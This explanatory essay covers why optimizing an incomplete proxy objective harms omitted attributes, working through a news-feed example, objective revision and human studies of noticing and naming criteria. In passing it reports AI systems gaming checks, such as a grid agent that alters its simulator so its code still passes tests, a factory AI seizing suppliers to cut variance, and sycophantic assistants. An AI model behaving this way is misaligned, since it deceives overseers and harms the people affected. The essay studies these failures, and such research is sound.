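# Attributes an overseer cannot yet name, and the limits of adding terms to an AI objective

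## Incomplete objectives and what happens to what they omit

In AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want, an incomplete objective is a goal that leaves out something its author cares about. Many AI systems have two main parts, an objective that scores every outcome and an optimization procedure that looks for behaviour that raises the score. A chess program's objective can be complete because winning is all that anyone wants from it. For most jobs, a complete objective is harder to write. A company that runs a news feed wants advertising revenue, and it may also want its users to come away informed and able to get along with each other, but only the revenue is already expressed as a number.

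The *overseer* is the person or group that sets the system's objective, watches the results and may change the objective. An *attribute* is a property of the world that the overseer values, such as the diversity of the articles in the feed. Overseers can rarely write down every attribute, let alone measure them all, so they give the system a *proxy objective*, which is measurable and which the system optimizes in place of everything they value. An attribute missing from the current proxy objective is an *unmentioned attribute*.

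Optimizing an objective can change the attributes it omits. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) warned that a system whose objective covers only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He compared the result to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) built a model precise enough to prove when the harm follows.

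### The model, and a news feed as an example

The model describes the state of the world as a list of L numbers, one for each attribute. The overseer's utility U is a single score for the whole state, and it rises when any attribute rises and the others stay the same. Because resources are finite, a constraint function C, which also rises with every attribute, must stay at or below zero. Beyond some point, raising one attribute therefore means lowering another. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

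The proxy objective depends on J attributes, where J is smaller than L, and increases with each of them. The system starts from some initial state, moves through feasible states, which respect both the constraint and the floors, and eventually raises the proxy as high as those limits allow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about the route it takes. Their system doesn't deceive anyone or resist correction, and the model contains no uncertainty.

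Their example is a content recommender whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the unweighted sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents the user's limited attention and screen space. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality is harder, and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers include only the first two in the proxy.

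Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start the recommender from a chronological or random ranking, with diversity and well-being high. The calculation below uses values that fit this description, 1 for each of the two proxy attributes and 7 each for diversity and well-being. In it, no value can fall below zero, the two proxy attributes rise together, and the system always uses the whole budget.

| Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
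|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, utility rises with the proxy. Ad revenue and engagement quality start low, and because the budget counts squares, raising a low value uses little of it. Utility peaks at 20, the maximum for any feasible state. After that, every gain in the proxy lowers utility. The loss is largest relative to the gain in the last row, where the proxy rises by 0.14 and utility falls by 1.86. An overseer who watched only the proxy would see progress in every row. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the optimization with every possible pair of attributes as the proxy, and each run ended with less utility than it started with.

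### Why omitted attributes fall to their floor

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in Theorem 1 that whenever the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute the objective omits is at its minimum possible value in that state.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system has settled while some unmentioned attribute, say diversity, is still above its floor. The constraint function rises with every attribute, so lowering diversity slightly frees some resource, which can be used to increase ad revenue by a small amount. The new state is feasible, and its proxy score is higher because the proxy rises with ad revenue and doesn't depend on diversity. The earlier state therefore didn't maximize the proxy, which contradicts the assumption that the system had settled.

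This argument does not use the overseer's utility. The system converts diversity into ad revenue whether the overseer cares about diversity a little or enormously. So the theorem does not show that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that it may even be optimal, since an overseer could have put almost no weight on diversity.

### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 makes the missing connection to utility under two conditions. The first is compactness, which means that for any level of utility, the set of states that satisfy the constraint (ignoring the floors) and reach at least that level must be closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are the natural way to meet this condition. In the main case that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out, each further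 unit of resource put into an attribute adds less utility, eventually close to none.

The second condition is that at least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor, meaning that its lowest possible value is very bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, given compactness, for any level of utility there is a floor low enough that fully optimizing the proxy leaves utility at or below that level. They also prove that without compactness, the guarantee fails for some proxy.

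The reasoning extends the proof of Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that some state has the highest proxy score among all feasible states with utility of at least, say, minus 100. If the floor is low enough, the system can start from that state and reduce an unmentioned attribute slightly to increase a mentioned one. The new state has a higher proxy score than any feasible state with utility of at least minus 100, so a system that maximizes the proxy must end up with utility below minus 100.

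*Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), by the philosopher Sven Neth, shows the role of the floor more simply, in an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. Utility is x + y, the constraint is 2<sup>x</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> ≤ 20, and the proxy is happiness alone. With a floor of zero under beauty, the system ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at 0. If the floor is lowered to minus 10, happiness rises to about 4.32, beauty drops to minus 10, and utility ends near minus 5.7. The system has given up ten units of beauty for less than a tenth of a unit of happiness. With a still lower floor, it would give up more beauty for even less additional happiness.

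Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the recommender as a case that meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but its loss is limited. A sum of squares rises with an attribute only while the attribute is positive, so pushing well-being below zero would use up budget instead of freeing it, and the system would gain nothing. The example does show utility rising and then falling below its starting point, which is the pattern that matters in practice. Unlimited loss requires something like Neth's constraint.

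Neth also doubts that compactness is the right condition. It excludes every utility function with a lower limit, but a bad proxy can surely harm an overseer even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth rescales x + y to run from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of states. Compactness now fails, yet the system ends in the same corner and the overseer is just as badly off. Neth's replacement, "Actual Balance", uses the starting point as the baseline. It requires that the proxy omit some attribute that is above its floor today, and that the fall of this attribute to its floor would leave the overseer worse off than today, whatever else improved. Together with Theorem 1, this shows that the proxy eventually does harm, which is a weaker claim than unlimited loss and much easier to believe about real institutions.

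### When omission does little harm

In the same small world, an overseer can sometimes benefit from an incomplete objective. Optimizing happiness lowers utility from 6 to 4.25 if happiness and beauty both start at 3, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if both start at 2. In the second case the system still reduces beauty to nothing, but the overseer gains slightly because the starting point was poor and the floor was high.

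Omitting an attribute is also harmless when giving up more of it for what the proxy measures always benefits the overseer. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Each unit of x the system gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much to the overseer. This holds however much x the system has already given up, so maximizing the proxy also maximizes utility.

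An omitted attribute can also escape harm when the model's assumptions don't hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) assumes that every attribute competes for the same resource. In the reviews published by NeurIPS, one referee fairly objected that the results depend heavily on such strict-increase assumptions. If a feed removes spam, revenue and well-being may both rise, so an objective that mentions only revenue can still improve well-being. Theorem 1 doesn't apply to omitted attributes that improve along with mentioned ones.

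The amount of optimization matters too. In the table, a system that stopped at the third row would have served its overseer perfectly, even though its objective omitted half of what mattered. The theorems describe the result of full optimization, but they give no estimate of how long optimization benefits the overseer before that point.

Asking for a modest amount instead of a maximum does not always keep optimisation in the range where it is beneficial. The Alignment Forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* gives the example of a factory AI that should make exactly 15 widgets and loses reward in proportion to the square of any miss. The expected penalty is the squared distance of the average from 15 plus the variance around that average. Ordinary work can bring the average to 15. But supplies fail and people interfere, so the AI is rewarded for building excess capacity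 and taking control of the suppliers to reduce the variance to almost nothing. The modest target for output thus becomes an extreme target for predictability. How much this matters depends on how capable the system is.

### What real feeds show

Recommenders are the only case in the model that researchers have measured at scale, and the results point in the direction the model predicts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter's ranking in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* and found that, compared with a reverse-chronological feed, it amplified emotionally charged content hostile to the other side. Researchers later surveyed 715 users of the platform, by then renamed X, about their values and compared the answers with their feeds. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's stated values than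 posts that matched them, according to Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026).

Both of those studies observed a company's algorithm from outside. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a randomized experiment on the social network Bluesky that gives firmer evidence about cause. The researchers built three feeds and randomly assigned 2,000 American users to them for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. The engagement-ranked feed showed users roughly 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 percent more after it. The third feed demoted toxic posts and the most prolific posters, and favoured constructive dialogue. It cut exposure to toxic content, and after the election its users reported enjoying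 the platform more than users of the engagement feed did.

None of this shows an attribute reaching its floor, and two months is a short time to test a theorem about the long run. The third feed counts a little against the model's assumption of tight trade-offs, since it reduced toxicity without reducing users' enjoyment. It is also a small success for the obvious remedy of adding the missing attribute to the objective. The researchers knew what the engagement objective left out, could name it and could score posts on it, so they added it to the ranking.

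### Adding what is missing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a general version of that remedy, *objective revision*, in which the overseer looks at what the system has done and replaces the proxy objective at regular intervals. They prove that, under further assumptions, this keeps improving utility.

A proxy must weigh attributes sensibly as well as include them. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include every attribute and get only the exchange rates wrong. It proves that when the feasible states are bounded, every point on the frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling, can be reached by some proxy of this kind. That includes the point the overseer likes least. In the paper's restaurant example, an AI system trained to care about both meals served and customer satisfaction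 can end up sacrificing satisfaction completely. If the recommender's proxy includes all four attributes but gives ad revenue ten times the weight of each of the others, the system ends at a utility of about 12.8, which is worse than the 14.1 it reached with two attributes missing. The proof establishes that such proxies exist, but not how likely training is to produce one.

An overseer can at least discuss wrong weights, because every attribute already has a name. Omitting an attribute that nobody has named is harder to correct, because the overseer has no term to add to the objective. Another of the NeurIPS referees pointed out that people are not aware of all the attributes to which their own utility is most sensitive, and considered this a large part of why objectives are difficult to specify. Users may feel that a feed has gotten worse months before anyone can say what it has lost, and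 a ranking system can't compute something as vague as "better".

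## What the proof that revision works assumes about the overseer

The proof that revising the objective keeps raising utility places conditions on both the system and the overseer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell discuss at some length the conditions on the system, which must waste nothing and must not change the world too fast. They say much less about the conditions on the overseer, which are the ones that fail when nobody has a name for an attribute.

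### The revision protocol

The overseer steps in at regular intervals. Each round has three steps.

1. The overseer sees every state the world has passed through so far, then sends the system either a proxy objective (the old one or a new one) or the signal OFF.
2. After OFF, the system stops changing the world. After a proxy, it chooses a route through feasible states along which the proxy rises towards the highest value it can reach. If the proxy is the same as before, the system stays on its old route.
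3. The world moves along that route until the next round.

If the overseer never changes the proxy, the original model still applies, and full optimization eventually causes harm. OFF means that harm is no longer guaranteed, because the overseer can stop the system first. The remaining question is how much good the system can do before it has to stop.

The first step assumes that the overseer can see all L attributes, including those that no proxy has ever included. This is generous, because the people who run a real feed mostly see the quantities they decided to measure. OFF helps the overseer less. It freezes the world in its current state, so it doesn't reverse any reduction the system has already made in an attribute.

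Proposition 3 shows that this protocol alone can't guarantee the overseer any benefit. In the proof, the system raises one mentioned attribute at a tiny rate ε and lowers one unmentioned attribute at the rate 1/ε. If ε is 0.01, a feed loses a hundred units of well-being in the time it takes to gain a hundredth of a unit of ad revenue. The system is still doing what the overseer asked, because the proxy is rising. However soon the next round comes, some ε is small enough to make utility fall before it. The most the overseer can guarantee is therefore a gain of zero, which they get by sending OFF immediately.

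### A system that wastes nothing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsatisfying and rule out the sabotage by assuming an "efficient robot". Such a robot does not move to a new state if another feasible state scores at least as well on the proxy, keeps every attribute at least as close to its current value, and keeps at least one strictly closer. An efficient recommender can still cut diversity, but only as far as needed to gain more revenue or engagement.

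Their proof uses the fact that, under this definition, an efficient system never raises an attribute that its proxy omits, which includes any attribute the overseer cannot yet name. Suppose the proxy omitted well-being and the system raised it. Returning well-being to its old value would free some resources, leave the proxy score unchanged and bring the state closer to where it began, so the system would not be efficient.

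### Sensitivity and Theorem 3

The overseer now needs a rule for choosing which attributes to mention. The rule depends on *sensitivity*, which measures how much utility changes per unit of resource moved into an attribute in the current state. For attribute i it is

(∂U/∂s<sub>i</sub>) ÷ (∂C/∂s<sub>i</sub>),

the extra utility from a small increase in the attribute, divided by the amount of the constraint that the increase uses up. In the recommender with equal weights, the constraint adds up squares, so an attribute with value v has sensitivity 1/(2v). Ad revenue at 1 has a sensitivity of 0.5, and diversity at 7 has a sensitivity of about 0.07. Moving a little of the budget from diversity to revenue therefore gains about seven times what it costs. Sensitivity describes the present state only. As revenue grows its sensitivity drops, and as diversity shrinks its sensitivity climbs.

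Theorem 3 requires the overseer to mention the J most sensitive attributes, each strictly more sensitive than every attribute left out. The proxy is the overseer's utility function U with the omitted attributes frozen at their current values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under these conditions, in some region around the current state, every efficient move that raises the proxy also raises true utility. They assume smooth functions, diminishing returns in U, and a constraint that gets no easier to satisfy as attributes grow.

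The reason is that an efficient system moves resources only from attributes with low sensitivity to attributes with high sensitivity. To a first approximation, each transfer produces a gain proportional to the distance moved. The error in this approximation grows with the square of the distance, so over short distances the gain exceeds the error. A referee in the published reviews of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compared the theorem to a small step of gradient descent, the standard method of improving a function by moving in its steepest direction, except that the step keeps only the largest few components of that direction.

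Proposition 4 combines these steps over repeated rounds. If the system moves slowly enough to stay inside the safe region between rounds, the overseer can recompute the sensitivities and send a new proxy each round, with another improvement guaranteed. The guarantee holds until more attributes are tied for most sensitive than one proxy can include.

To show that revision can reach the best feasible state, and not just improve on the current one, Proposition 5 adds the assumption that the system holds every unmentioned attribute constant. In each round, the overseer includes only two attributes in the proxy, the most sensitive and the least sensitive, and the system trades the second for the first. Utility rises until all sensitivities are equal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this state is the best feasible one if no resources are idle.

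### A limit on number is not a limit on vocabulary

The model's only restriction on what the overseer can say is that a proxy may mention at most J<sup>max</sup> attributes, a number smaller than L. The overseer may choose any attributes within that limit and pick a completely different set in the next round. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplement with the proofs, describes the overseer as someone who has a large set of attributes in mind and "must decide which attributes to inform the robot about".

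Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell motivate the restriction with cognitive limits as well as engineering ones, but their model limits only the number of attributes a proxy can include. If well-being became the most sensitive attribute, the overseer in Proposition 4 would add it to the next proxy.

The instructions for writing that proxy assume the overseer knows even more. To rank attributes by sensitivity, the overseer must know the slopes of U and C in every direction, including those of attributes they have never mentioned. To write the proxy, they must evaluate U itself with those attributes frozen. This second requirement is mild when utility is a plain sum, because the frozen terms are constants and drop out. It is harder to meet when attributes interact. If engagement is worth more to users who are doing well, the right weight on engagement depends on the current level of well-being, and an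 overseer with no concept of well-being would have to supply a number that depends on it.

Now suppose the overseer has a fixed *shared vocabulary*, the set of attributes that they can state and the system can represent, and values at least one attribute outside it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't consider this case, but their results settle part of it. Every proxy draws on the vocabulary, so every proxy omits the unnamed attribute, however often the overseer revises. Theorem 2, on the unlimited harm from fully optimizing an incomplete objective, therefore applies to any proxy the overseer leaves running, provided its conditions on compactness and on a low enough floor for the unnamed attribute hold.

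Theorem 2 doesn't cover an overseer who keeps switching from one incomplete proxy to another, or one who sends OFF in time. A weaker result holds for these overseers. An efficient system never raises an attribute that its proxy omits, so the unnamed attribute can't recover in any round, whichever proxies the overseer picks, though a revision may stop it from falling further.

### A recommender whose overseer has no word for well-being

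Take the recommender again, and let the overseer care about well-being three times as much as about anything else:

utility = ad revenue + engagement quality + diversity + 3 × well-being.

The squares of the four values still cannot add up to more than 100, and no value can fall below zero. The feed starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, which gives a utility of 30. The best feasible state has the first three attributes at about 2.9 and well-being at about 8.7, for a utility of 34.6.

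This overseer may mention three attributes at once but has no word for well-being. The proxy is the sum of the other three attributes, so it includes everything the overseer can name, with the right weights. The definition of efficiency still allows the system to leave diversity at 7 for most of its route while raising revenue and engagement at the expense of well-being.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility | Sensitivity of revenue | Sensitivity of well-being |
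|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 2.15 | 7 | 6.46 | 11.3 | 30.7 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 7 | 5.74 | 13 | 30.2 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 7 | 4.36 | 15 | 28.1 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 0.10 | 1.50 |
| 5.77 | 5.77 | 0 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 0.09 | no limit |

Utility peaks in the second row, where the two sensitivities cross. Before that point, revenue and engagement are the two most sensitive attributes, and a proxy made of just those two would satisfy Theorem 3, so the overseer's lack of a word for well-being does no harm yet. After the crossing, well-being is the most sensitive attribute. A proxy now has to include it to satisfy the theorem, and this overseer cannot write one that does.

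The loss of well-being causes this, because the sensitivity of well-being is 3 divided by twice its value and so rises as well-being falls. The first rounds of revision go well, but then the guarantee stops holding, and nothing in revenue, engagement or diversity shows when. By the last row, the proxy has almost doubled.

The next step depends on whether the overseer can name well-being. An overseer who can name it adds it to the proxy at the second row, with its weight of 3, and removes diversity to make room. Diversity is now the least sensitive attribute, so Theorem 3 applies again. The system starts to draw on diversity, and utility can rise to 34.6, where all four sensitivities are equal and the overseer should send OFF. If the overseer forgets, the system drives diversity to zero and utility settles at 33.2, still higher than at the start.

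Another overseer feels that the feed is getting worse but can't say how. If they send OFF exactly at the peak, they keep 30.7, a gain of 0.7 out of a possible 4.6. But a vague unease takes time to form. If they send OFF at the fourth row, utility stays at 28.1, which is worse than if they had never turned the system on. An overseer who learned to name well-being equally late could still get the system to restore it, because nothing in this model is irreversible and a proxy that includes well-being rewards restoring it.

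An overseer who neither names the loss nor feels it leaves the proxy running and ends at 17.3.

The peak of 30.7 depends on the route the system takes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the system as a black box, so it might take a better one. If it first evened out revenue, engagement and diversity at about 4.1 each and left well-being at 7, utility would reach 33.4 before it fell. An overseer with no word for well-being cannot do better than that, because well-being can never rise above 7 for them. In this example, then, the missing word reduces utility by only about 1.3 units if the system takes the best route and somebody stops it at the right moment. Most of the damage comes from having no way to tell when to stop the system, since every route ends at 17.3 if nobody does.

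Two overseers in this story each mention three of four attributes and let the system run to the end. The one who omits diversity finishes at 33.2, and the one who omits well-being finishes at 17.3. Only the omission of well-being meets Neth's condition for harm, which is that the complete loss of the omitted attribute would leave the overseer worse off than today, whatever else improved.

Under the stricter assumptions of Proposition 5, the limit on how many attributes an overseer can name at once stops mattering. An overseer who can name all four attributes, but only two at a time, still reaches the full 34.6 through a series of swaps. One who can name revenue, engagement and diversity all at once, but not well-being, stays at 33.4 however many rounds there are, because no swap involves well-being.

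### What the referees objected to

One of the four NeurIPS referees of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper objected that Theorem 3 and Proposition 4 seem to assume the set of most sensitive attributes is known. Computing that set requires the true utility function, but an overseer who had that function could give it to the system as the objective and would have no incomplete proxy to revise. The referee added that the computation also requires the constraint function, which describes how every attribute trades off against every other and is also hard to obtain in a complex environment.

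The criticism slightly overstates the case. In the model, an overseer could know U perfectly and still be unable to convey all of it at once, because a proxy can include only J<sup>max</sup> attributes. Revision solves that problem by letting the overseer convey a long list a few attributes at a time. But the referee is right that much of the difficulty is that people don't know everything that belongs on the list.

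Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell agreed in their reply, which NeurIPS published with the reviews, that computing sensitivity is a non-trivial problem. They wrote that they did not mean to imply their solutions were easy to implement, and that they hoped the theory would motivate and organize research on such problems. The referee answered that the reply had not really addressed the comments, and left the evaluation unchanged.

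The other three complained mainly about the setting. One found it too restricted to apply directly to any real reinforcement learning problem, and suspected that it looked more general than it was. Another thought that no one could write down such a model for a realistic problem with millions of states. The last rejected the setup outright for two reasons. It presupposes AI with general capabilities, which no system had in 2020, and a fixed list of numbers that maps to a single score may not capture human preferences at all. The first reason is much weaker now that AI agents with broad access to tools are in ordinary use. The second still holds, and it is a more basic problem than missing names, because if preferences don't take the form of a list, naming more attributes can't fully capture them.

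Two of these three referees raised their scores after Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell promised a simpler presentation and the recommender example. The meta-reviewer accepted the paper as a novel formalization of widely held ideas, and judged that its technical contributions outweighed the doubts about real-world use. That seems a fair verdict on the proof, which shows that revision can work for an overseer who knows what they value, but not that overseers know this.

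Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell listed uncertainty about preferences, limits on human rationality and the combination of several people's preferences as topics for future work. They also expected useful results from studying the communication channel between human and machine. A restricted vocabulary would fit within that study, though they don't mention one.

### Later models keep the assumption

Six years later, whether revision prevents serious harm is still an open theoretical question. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a designer who sends an AI system a message of limited length, from which the system builds an objective that is never revised. They prove that if the system is capable enough and the objective scores only outcomes, a safe objective needs an impractically long message under their conditions. In their example of a coding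 agent that runs software for a company, describing one outcome might take terabytes. A safe objective would have to cover perhaps millions or billions of outcomes, because no particular outcome is guaranteed to be attainable.

The proof again limits the length of the designer's message but lets it contain any information about what the designer wants. Marklund and colleagues expect continual updating of the objective to ease the designer's burden, but leave to future work the conditions under which it would avert catastrophe. They also note that designers can usually patch an objective once they have identified a failure. In their example, an agent that manages an electricity grid has an incentive to limit outages. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. An engineer who discovers this can forbid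 both actions in a sentence. But they argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Revision makes such a list unnecessary, but still depends on someone identifying each failure when it occurs.

A model in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) comes closer to revision as companies practise it. The quality of an AI system's work has N dimensions, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The system divides a fixed budget of effort among the dimensions, guided partly by the evaluation and partly by what it has absorbed of the designer's real goals. Wang and Huang prove that the dimensions outside the evaluation never get more effort than the designer would want, and typically get less. If the system has absorbed some of the real goals, these dimensions still carry some weight in its choices, but the weight can be too small for them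 to get any effort. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is harsher, because the system gives an omitted attribute no weight.

Wang and Huang turn the result into a procedure for finding weak spots before deployment. The designer identifies the N dimensions, estimates how much each one matters, computes how strongly the evaluation rewards it, and ranks the dimensions by the ratio of reward to importance. A high ratio suggests that a dimension will get too much effort, and a low ratio suggests too little. The procedure is useful for finding dimensions that the designer recognizes but the evaluation neglects. However, a dimension missing from the designer's list never enters the ranking, and nothing in the ranking shows the omission. Wang and Huang acknowledge that N depends on how the analyst divides up quality. Their theorem holds for any division in which K is smaller than N, but the procedure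 can't be carried out without an actual list of dimensions.

Their account of tools makes the list look harder to maintain. Each tool adds at least one dimension, whether the system uses it correctly, and each pair of tools that interact adds another. If every pair interacts, ten tools add at least 55 dimensions and twenty add at least 210. The number of attributes an overseer must name to revise such a system's objective therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of tools.

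### How much of the list people can produce

Psychologists can test the referee's claim that people don't know the attributes that matter most to them. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked MBA students to write down every objective that mattered in choosing a business school, a decision they had all recently made. The students then saw a master list of 28 objectives, ticked the ones relevant to them and matched those to the objectives they had written down.

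The 62 students who completed the task correctly had written down 7.4 objectives on average, and then ticked 13.6 on a list. Of those 13.6, 6.0 matched something they had already written, and 7.6 were objectives they recognized as their own only when they saw them in print. 71 percent of the students had missed at least one of their own top five objectives, and 10 percent had missed the most important one. Bond and colleagues mention as a possible explanation that some students may not have tried very hard. Still, they found the same pattern in two further studies, one of them on a decision the students were facing at the time, and in a case study at a technology company.

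People do much better when they are given the list of attributes. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each option described by nine attributes. Participants then estimated how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these estimates with the weights that best explained the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which makes an accurate report easy, but the correlations fell only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52, when the researchers excluded such participants.

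These weights aren't quite sensitivities, which also depend on the resources each attribute requires. But the two sets of results suggest that people can roughly meet one requirement of Theorem 3, ranking the attributes in front of them, and are bad at meeting another, making sure that no attribute is missing. In the business school experiment, a master list repaired most of the damage because the experimenters and earlier students had already named the missing objectives. An overseer has no such list when the feed is losing something that no one has yet described.

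## Noticing that something is wrong before being able to say what

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's protocol, the overseer looks at the state of the world and sends a better proxy. That combines four separate steps. A feed can leave its users worse off (*being affected*). Some users may feel that the feed has got worse (*noticing*). Someone may work out that they no longer see posts by people they disagree with (*naming*). An engineer may then turn that description into a number that the ranking system can compute for every post (*scoring*). The objective changes only after scoring, and people can get stuck at any earlier step.

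### Affected without noticing

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. They set up one version of the model to endorse the user's actions and another not to. People who got the endorsing version rated themselves 25 percent more in the right than the other group did, and were 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, so an overseer who relied on those ratings would have picked the endorsing version.

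In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for this. Some noticed a problem only later, when they regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Severe cases were rare, and Sharma and colleagues allow that the ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer to the assistant, in which case these users lost less than it seems.

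People can even fail to notice that their own choice has been reversed. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 participants picked the better of two AI answers, a standard way of collecting human preferences for training. Four times per participant, the next page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one and asked for reasons. Participants missed 91 percent of these swaps. Some gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen, so their original preference still influenced them although they reported nothing odd. But a participant who skimmed the second page could produce much the same data, so the result is better evidence about paid annotation than about the limits of self-knowledge.

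### Noticing without a name

Developers of AI products call their informal first impressions "vibe checks". Of the 19 practitioners whom van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), 12 began their evaluations this way, and only three of those 12 could explain at all clearly what they did. One, who worked on an educational platform, tried to "dissect my vibing" whenever an output seemed bad, asking himself what exactly he disliked. Over time he built a long list of quality markers, which he gave to a language model as criteria, though he kept the final decision for himself.

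A person can score something without having a word for it. One designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same prompt for many fictional characters, asked herself whether each line sounded like the character in her head, and entered a mark in a spreadsheet. But she had to give every mark herself, and a system that produces thousands of outputs an hour needs a criterion that works without her.

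This kind of noticing is common, at least among enthusiasts. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers from social media, nearly all of them daily users of AI tools. Of these, 86 percent had come across a model that "felt" significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. From a list of things benchmarks might miss, they most often chose fit with their own workflow and style. Like the ticks in Bond and colleagues' experiment, these choices show what people recognize, which may be more than they could have named unaided.

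Itzhak and colleagues then tried to supply the missing names. From the survey and 40 public comparisons of models, they listed eleven dimensions on which people judge answers, including clarity, mental effort and loss of control, and seven on which people vary their test prompts. They rewrote standard coding problems to suit different kinds of user and had language models judge the answers from each user's point of view. For a beginner, one model's win rate against another rose from 3 percent on the original problems to 77 percent on the personalized ones, while neutral rewording raised it only to 6 percent. Naming what users care about can reverse a ranking, although the users here were short descriptions and the judges were language models.

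### Criteria drift

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of how people get from a reaction to a criterion. It presents EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's output. The tool suggests criteria, and the developer edits them and grades a sample of outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each criterion, EvalGen then writes several candidate checks, either as code or as instructions to another language model, and keeps the one that best matches the grades.

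Nine industry practitioners, who had all built products on language models, tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. They worked with a simple task, in which a model had read 100 tweets and was supposed to extract up to three well-known entities from each, describe each entity in a sentence, and leave out hashtags.

Shankar and colleagues found that participants' standards changed as they graded outputs. They call this *criteria drift* and describe two forms, each of which they saw in five of the nine participants. In one, people wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new type of bad output. In the other, they kept a criterion but changed its meaning. For example, two participants began by marking down any output in which an extracted entity was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough if most of the entities were proper nouns. One of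 the two admitted to giving some bad grades only to stay consistent with earlier ones, even though the output seemed fine.

People need criteria to grade outputs, but they have to grade outputs to find out what their criteria are. As one participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." People can still start with a rough criterion and improve it with each round of grading. But a list of criteria written before anyone has seen an output will be incomplete, and early grades may no longer reflect what the grader wants.

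The system has to act on an incomplete objective before the overseer can find out what is missing, so some bad results come before the objective can be revised. These are a few bad bullet points when the system lists names taken from tweets, but they may be months of lower well-being when it runs a news feed.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because their participants adapted their criteria to the outputs in front of them. They compare this to a court, where judges must keep refining the standard as new cases arrive. The claim is plausible, but a study of nine people in 40-minute sessions can't establish it. Few participants had time for a second round, and none used their checks on a live product.

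### Criteria that come from the outputs themselves

The most direct follow-up supports the finding but casts some doubt on how to interpret it. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used such services. Each participant read a request to an AI system, such as one for dietary advice for someone with Crohn's disease, and listed criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers from different models and revised or extended their list.

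Criteria drifted again once the dietitians had read the answers. Beforehand, they wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand. Afterwards, they wrote an average of 4.2 each. Many of the added criteria responded to mistakes and gaps in the answers. For example, one dietitian ruled out paleo diets and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. Language models given the same exercise mostly turned what was already in the answers into criteria, rather than responding to mistakes and gaps. This is encouraging for human oversight, because an overseer has to notice what an output lacks as well as judge what it contains.

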